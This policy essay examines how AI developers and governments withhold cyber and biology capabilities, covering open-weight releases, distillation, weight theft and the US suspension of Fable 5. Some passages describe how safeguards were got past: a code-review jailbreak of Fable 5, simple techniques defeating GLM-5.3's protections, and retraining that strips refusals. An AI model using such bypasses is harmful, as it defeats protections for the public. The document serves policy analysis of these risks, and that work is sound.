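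Anthropic's later start in biology may explain part of the delay, but the vetting is also harder. A break-in test of a computer system is legitimate if the owner agrees to it, as when a bank approves an attack on its own network, whereas nobody can agree on behalf of everyone a dangerous virus might infect.

Credentials are also less informative in biology than in security. A security researcher can point to flaws they reported that maintainers then fixed, which is direct evidence of using dangerous skills responsibly. A biologist's degrees and publications mostly show competence, and competent people are also the best able to misuse the model. The misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September involved researchers it associated with "state actors of concern". Such researchers may have real laboratories and impressive qualifications, so checking that they are scientists would not exclude them.

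Mistakes are also harder to notice in biology. If someone misuses a security account, the attack may leave traces in computer logs, but a developer can't tell from a conversation about an experiment how somebody uses the advice in a laboratory months later.

Judging institutions avoids some of the problems of judging individuals, because a university can supervise its laboratories and has biosafety staff who see what happens in them. OpenAI's special access scheme works this way. But it disadvantages small companies, independent scientists and laboratories in poorer countries, which may do equally careful work but are less likely to have the paperwork or an existing contract with OpenAI.

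## What changes when anyone can download the model?

Trusted access works because the developer runs the model and can turn people away. The developer loses that control when it publishes the model's parameters, or weights. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, and in cyber-offence they trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months. An ability that an American developer reserves for vetted users can therefore be available to everyone within a year.

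### What the developer gives up

A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine or a rented server, so the developer never sees the requests and has no account to suspend. An attacker would not run a classifier that the developer published along with the model.

Mistakes also become permanent, because a developer can't update or delete copies that people have already downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible". By contrast, when someone reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that protected the model for all users at once.

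Users can also retrain a downloaded model, and OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss showed that this removes refusals fairly easily. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. A model's size is a slightly better barrier. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs at least 217 gigabytes to run (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That rules out most home computers, but an attacker can rent a large enough server.

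### Which protections stay with the model?

Any protection for a downloaded model has to be in its parameters. Refusal training is the most common protection and the weakest. O'Brien and colleagues found that data filtering lasts longer, but someone with the missing text can still restore the knowledge with little effort.

Researchers are also trying to make safeguards harder to remove. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance, adds defences meant to survive retraining. Another, Deep-Lock, encrypts the parameters so that only someone with a key can modify the model. Özcan and colleagues consider both promising but at an early stage. Encryption also brings back the problem of deciding who gets a key, and keys can leak.

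At present, a developer can make a downloaded model harder to misuse in biology, mainly by filtering its training data, but can do much less about cyber-offence.

### What open-weight developers do before release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. The model card, under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability", reports that these skills developed faster than expected and that the largest gains were in the later stages of an attack. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, up from 77.2 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, where the model has to turn a flaw into a working attack, the score rose more, from 24.4 to 54.4.

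A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was the first case they knew of in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying an open release. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) also lists Z.ai's safeguards: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Whoever runs the model controls the screening and monitoring, so an attacker running a downloaded copy faces only the training.

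Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners before the release. That is enough time to run tests, but it gives defenders very little time to fix the flaws the model can find. Even Anthropic's shortened disclosure deadline will allow maintainers 30 days for a single serious flaw.

The remaining safeguards proved weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this comparison. But government testers have found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely refused cyber tasks and that its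 refusals were easy to overcome.

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, tried to reduce the hacking skill itself. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still usually succeeded and outperformed the previous Kimi model.

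The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot filtered late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. If K3 had already learned from text about hacking, removing such text from the later stages would not have erased what it learned. Any ability the model did lose may also be easy to restore with further training. Extra cyber training barely helped gpt-oss, which had already been trained extensively in similar skills, but a model without that training could gain more.

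Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak standard if the frontier includes closed models. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted users, and a downloadable model that equalled it would satisfy Moonshot's rule while giving the same capability to everyone.

Both companies' announced precautions concern cyber-offence. Neither seems to have published a comparable account of testing or filtering for hazardous biology, and DeepSeek-V3.1's very low refusal rate on SecureBio's dangerous questions doesn't suggest that DeepSeek took much care with biology. OpenAI did far more with gpt-oss: it filtered biology data and tested a deliberately harmful copy. But Western developers haven't been consistent either. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against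 its own safety framework, and that the French company Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs.

### How far behind are the open models?

AISI estimates the lag by finding the closed model that an open model matches on AISI's tests, then counting the months between their releases. Its estimate for cybersecurity was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026. The table adds an estimate of general ability from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's latest comparison, from *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

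| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | General ability | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |

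The comparison with Mythos 5 rests on few runs. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These results are consistent with the models being equal or with either being somewhat better. The networks had no active defenders. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

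Moonshot's models improved quickly between its two releases. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. In the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, while the American models averaged 28.5. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20. Three months later, Kimi K3's successor matched Mythos 5, though on different tests.

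On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later, and in September Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived". They described similar kinds of ability, which is weaker evidence than equal performance would be. AISI's Kimi result is better evidence, and Moonshot also released that model's weights before December. Two Chinese companies are not yet "many", but Anthropic was right about the direction and, for the fastest rivals, a little too optimistic about how much time defenders had.

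Open models have not caught up with the current frontier. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 solved Zero Energy, the hardened range that GPT-6 Astra solved. Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

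The lag is probably slightly shorter than AISI's figures, because AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance out of the open models. But AISI measures the lag from each closed model's release, and developers have their models for some time before that.

The estimate for biology is much rougher, and AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other fields. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the gap in general ability at four to eight months, and CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 falls in the middle of that range. Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable guess for biological knowledge, but a model trained on filtered data could be further behind.

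Even a longer lag would matter less in biology, because the closed models reached the level of concern earlier. OpenAI began treating its models as High in biology in July 2025, and GLM-5.2 is roughly as capable as a model OpenAI released five months later. Unless Z.ai filtered a lot of biology out of the training data, people can probably already download a model that knows about as much biology as the first models OpenAI thought needed special safeguards.

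### Copying a model through its answers

A withheld ability can also spread without anyone publishing the original model. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it through an ordinary customer account, usually in breach of the terms of service.

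Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly in cyber-offence. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced cyber requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little hacking. If that explanation is right, the classifiers protected Anthropic's cyber capability from copying as well as from direct misuse.

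The explanation is plausible but unproven, since K3 might have had too little practice on long tasks. It also offers limited reassurance, because Kimi K3.1 Pro later reached the level of Mythos 5 even though Moonshot says it removed cyber data. A company that copies only a model's programming skill may therefore gain much of the cyber skill later, as its own training improves.

Spotting distillation is harder when the copied answers are about ordinary programming, because the requests look like any customer's. Limiting who can use a model protects better against distillation than blocking particular subjects. Someone who wanted to copy Mythos 5 would first have to get into a vetted account, then request enough answers to look suspicious.

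### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the whole model without the classifiers around it, including capabilities the developer never offered. Theft is much harder than distillation, but a stolen model could spread as widely as a published one if the thief sold it, posted it or stored it carelessly.

In August 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, assessed four developers' claims about how well they protect their model weights. Anthropic said it was highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals, but its standard did not cover many insiders. The post objected that an outsider could break in through one of those insiders' accounts. Google DeepMind claimed only the second level on a five-level security scale, which the post found credible but inadequate. OpenAI gave almost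 no details. xAI claimed to be secure against motivated non-state attackers, which the post considered very implausible.

None of the four claimed to be secure against states, which according to the post would require the fifth level. The assessment is more than a year old, and OpenAI has since begun encrypting Astra's checkpoints. But the problem seems to remain, since Anthropic itself thinks a determined state could probably get unrestricted use of Mythos 5's biology skills. Each capable open-weight release makes theft less worthwhile, because an attacker can download something nearly as good.

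### The case for open weights

Open-weight models have benefits that hosted ones can't fully match. A hospital or bank can run one without sending its data to another company. Users can adapt it, and the developer can't change or withdraw it. This control has mattered more since June 2026, when, as Martin recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A foreign company that relies on a hosted American model could suddenly lose access to it.

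Researchers also need weights for some safety work, including part of AISI's own. Outsiders who can inspect a model may find problems that its developer missed. However, developers of "open" models usually release only the weights and keep the training data private, so outsiders can't reproduce the model or check a company's claim to have filtered the data.

The defence argument for open models is the most relevant to withholding. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield", and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) recounts a good example. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on American models got in the way, and a victim in the middle of an attack can't wait for a developer to approve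 an application for access.

Lower prices help defenders too. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Moonshot says open models also let more organisations check old software that gets little attention.

Open models also make it easier for attackers to find flaws. Defenders have to confirm and fix each flaw, which already takes much longer than finding it, while an attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed. Open models clearly help organisations with the staff to act on the results, but they could leave a small organisation worse off if it runs old software and has nobody to maintain it. The defensive argument is weaker still in biology, which has no comparably quick fixes.

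### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it closed. They wrote the proposal in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. Before each release, the developer would test the model against specific threats, using thresholds that government AI safety institutes had developed with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. The results would determine how open the release could be:

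- Most models would remain free for anyone to download.
- If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet researchers in this way.
- Other users could work with such a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them run experiments without getting the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

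A 2-billion-parameter model and a frontier model pose very different risks even though both are called "open", and the proposal accounts for this well. It would also allow some research that a ban on publishing weights would stop.

Vetted downloads are the weakest part of this approach, because one dishonest or careless recipient can make the model public for good. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Sandboxes avoid this, but they cost money to run, and a researcher who needs to alter the model's parameters may find them too restrictive. They also return control of access to the operator, which many supporters of open models want to avoid.

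A larger problem is that developers would have to agree on the tiers. Özcan and colleagues point to May 2025, when Anthropic added special safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of its possible weapons risk. That month DeepSeek published an update of its open-weight R1 model that did better than Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common test existed to check. If one major open-weight developer ignored the tiers, the system would mostly restrict the models of more careful developers.

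Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could leave most of the world without the most capable models, and that the technical safeguards they hope will eventually allow wider release are unreliable today. Z.ai's delay suggests a simpler first step for cyber-offence, which is to give defenders a model some months before publishing its weights. This would need no new safeguards. The danger from known flaws would fall as people fixed them, but a delay would do much less to reduce biological risks.

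## Who decides what is withheld, developers or governments?

Z.ai and Moonshot decided for themselves how long to withhold their weights, just as Anthropic and OpenAI had decided who could use their strongest models. In June 2026 the US government overruled one of these decisions, and Anthropic had to switch off a model it had released to the public three days earlier. No American statute clearly gives the government that power. The European Union has written a similar power into law, while California and New York mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing.

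### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone on Tuesday 9 June, and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer.

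On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Commerce Department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

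### What was the government worried about?

The government has said little in public about its reasons. In the letter Bloomberg published on 16 June, Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

The fullest explanation comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. According to Sacks, a company trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The company was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing power.

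RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports a different reason from an unnamed official, who said the models had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could take several weeks. A better classifier would address Sacks's concern but not this one. The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, which fits Sacks's account somewhat better.

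In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call, but he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order because this kind of letter doesn't need such a review. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. CAISI's testers reportedly thought well of Fable 5's safeguards, so it would help to know what they told the department before it sent the letter.

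### Anthropic's objection and the retest

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would practically stop new releases, because nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

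Anthropic then reviewed Amazon's report, tested other models on the same problems, and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Every model in the retest could write that code too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

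If this is right, the reported findings added no risk, and attackers lost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. But the company with the most to gain from this result ran the test, and the test doesn't show whether a more skilled person could have taken the same method further. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the advanced skills that set Mythos 5 apart.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a reasonable case for acting before anyone has settled such questions. It calls a fast, broad suspension the conservative choice, since officials can stop the possible harm first and examine the technical evidence later. This is convincing for a suspension of a few days but less so for one of eighteen days, because Anthropic had said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, a claim government testers could have checked quickly.

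When the controls ended, Anthropic made several commitments to the government:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.
- It will promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will share its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
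- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

None of these commitments gives the government a formal veto. In practice Anthropic kept coordinating with officials over which partners could have Mythos 5, even though the legal order had ended.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence and takes effect at once, without public rule-making. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Lutnick's letter was the first known to be used against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

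The legal difficulty is that a user abroad receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export-control bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress has also been considering a bill that would extend the bureau's power to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers think it lacks that power now.

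The government could reply that access amounts to handing over the technology, because it makes distillation possible. *Harvard Law Review* finds this argument weak because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. Rozenshtein is slightly more sympathetic to the government and thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, partly because the rules cover information needed to make controlled items, and a model's answer might contain such information.

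An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, so that case may never settle the question.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, to help develop classified benchmarks for AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

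Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and officials help choose those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

A developer can't opt out of an NSA benchmarking assessment and may not even learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA can test a public model without the company's help, but it would normally need cooperation to test one still in development.

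The order does not mention biology, so a model could be far more dangerous than its predecessors in that field without becoming a covered frontier model. The July policy on high-risk biological research mostly does not restrict computational work either. American developers therefore still largely decide what to withhold in biology.

Government testing before release predates the order. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments under voluntary agreements, some on models with reduced safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. The White House was still urging Meta to sign in late June, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026), although SecureWorld had reported that every major American developer was taking part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*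 (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if a major developer declines to join or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the request of two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release.

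OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, whereas OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI complied but objected that this process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the model from defenders as well as everyone else. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

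OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 to be below its Critical level and had planned an open launch. The government therefore wanted more withheld than OpenAI's own rules required, and got it without issuing an order.

Critics on the left and right say the US government has in effect introduced AI licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had created a compulsory approval system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion from the left and described the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

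Kessler's testimony supports them. He told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path. Companies will take that seriously after watching a competitor lose its main product for eighteen days. The legal basis for the threat is weak, though. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without existing statutory authority or a new law from Congress.

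### What the agencies have produced

The order's clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, started on 14 July, twelve days late. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry and coordinates fixes, but it cannot require companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought its promises were overblown but that it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. That would be useful because maintainers already receive far more reports than they can handle.

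The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not reveal its contents. They presented it on 4 August to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. What outsiders know comes mostly from people briefed on that day's meetings, who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026):

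- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models and does not restrict them once they are public.
- During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

Limiting employees' access could reduce the kind of danger that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But officials asked companies to submit models nearly ready for launch, so the review would come after most of the development work. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting such incidents, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026). People at the briefing could not photograph the document, so the companies supposed to follow it have had to rely partly on memory.

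The framework excludes open models, including the Chinese models closest to the American frontier. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a policy adviser who thought the framework was never the right tool for those models, because it depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that some American developers of open models are unhappy about the exclusion because they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A coalition from left and right wants the framework published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

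In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### What the law requires elsewhere

Rules on frontier models can require a company to disclose information, test a model or withhold it. Most require much more disclosure than withholding.

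| Rule | Disclosure | Testing | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing to the public | Voluntary review before release, cyber only | None required |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Reports to the European Commission, with some published summaries | Required | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports and incident reports | Developer chooses its tests and reports the results | None required |
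| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | None required |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Advance registration of listed exports for now | None reported | Government can refuse an export licence |

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules on paper. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, contrasts the Act's binding duties and significant penalties with the lighter American approach. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then reduce the risks, report serious incidents and evaluate the model, including by trying to misuse it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a company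 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The EU's code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Every signatory must assess the risks of cyber-offence and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory agrees to release a model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It judges this against risk tiers it has defined itself, so the EU also relies initially on the developer to decide what to withhold.

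California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving a person expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal closely directs could therefore fall outside the definition.

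In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Under the revised law, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a dangerous model trained efficiently, and many small biology models fall far below it.

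China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one stated aim. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using it from abroad through a website, an app or an API. This is almost the reverse of the American order on Fable 5, which blocked foreigners from using a model that never left Anthropic's servers.

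China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public and offer simpler licensing for open-source exports. Beijing could therefore use them to stop the release of a model's weights, but they don't require officials to block a model for being good at hacking or biology. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

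### Who should hold the authority?

Developers know their own models best and can retrain a classifier within days. Governments know more about what foreign attackers are trying to do and can compare models from several companies. Some governments also have technical skill, as AISI showed when it built Zero Energy. The Fable 5 order reflects poorly on government expertise, but perhaps mostly because the officials who issued it were not the ones who test models.

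Expert agencies can also make mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes that research centres that already work for the Pentagon should check the tests, and that the government's standards institute should publish criteria for trusted partners.

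Governments ought to be more accountable than companies, because voters can remove them and courts can overrule them. In this case the public learned more from Anthropic than from the government, because Anthropic published its safeguards, its objection and the results of its retest. But Anthropic chose what to include, and nobody outside the company could have made it publish the rest. Companies can also drop their own commitments. A secret government framework doesn't solve this problem, because outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it fairly.

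Governments have more potential to abuse this power than developers do. A company that unfairly refuses a customer may lose that customer to a competitor, but a government can close off every American model at once. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party's campaign early access to a model, or delays a model to help a competitor that the president's family has invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein recounts that the defence secretary celebrated the Fable 5 order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic.

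Courts have split on that earlier dispute. In August a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, and in September an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This history makes a private letter with no stated reason a particularly bad way to use such a power, though it doesn't prove that the Fable 5 order was retaliation.

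Few of the critics want to leave the decision entirely to companies. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found the risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided it disclosed the action and courts could review it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight in a civilian agency. Kessler, by contrast, told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also objects to the secret framework, but because he sees it as arbitrary and burdensome licensing.

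A temporary power set out in law seems better than either the June letter or company discretion alone. Developers would still decide first, as they do under the EU code, but the government would have to give reasons for overruling them and lift the restriction by a deadline. If the law had also required officials to compare a jailbroken model with what was already available, they would have had to run something like Anthropic's retest themselves.

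A government power to order withholding would be easier to use fairly in cybersecurity than in biology. A judge who doubted the government's case could ask an independent tester whether other models produce the same exploit, and could have an answer within days. In biology, the judge would mostly have to choose between experts, because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment.

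## Which comparisons shape the debate, and do they hold?

An official or a judge who can't test a model directly will probably compare it to something more familiar. Each side in the debate over withholding uses its own comparisons and its own terms for the same events.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, called this a "differential access program" for a model that posed a national security risk. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Tech Brew, described a private company holding "zero-day exploits of almost every major software project". Both descriptions are fair, though the first suggests a sensible precaution and the second a private arsenal.

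David Sacks said the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension made a cyber weapon usable. But a security researcher who had reviewed the findings, quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, said the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

### Nuclear non-proliferation

People who compare AI to nuclear technology usually want an international agency and tight control of whatever is essential to an attack. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has held up the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example for AI, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI, who have called for a regulator on that scale. NPSGlobal's *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* calls a model's weights the "fissile core" of AI and recommends that developers protect them instead of publishing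 them.

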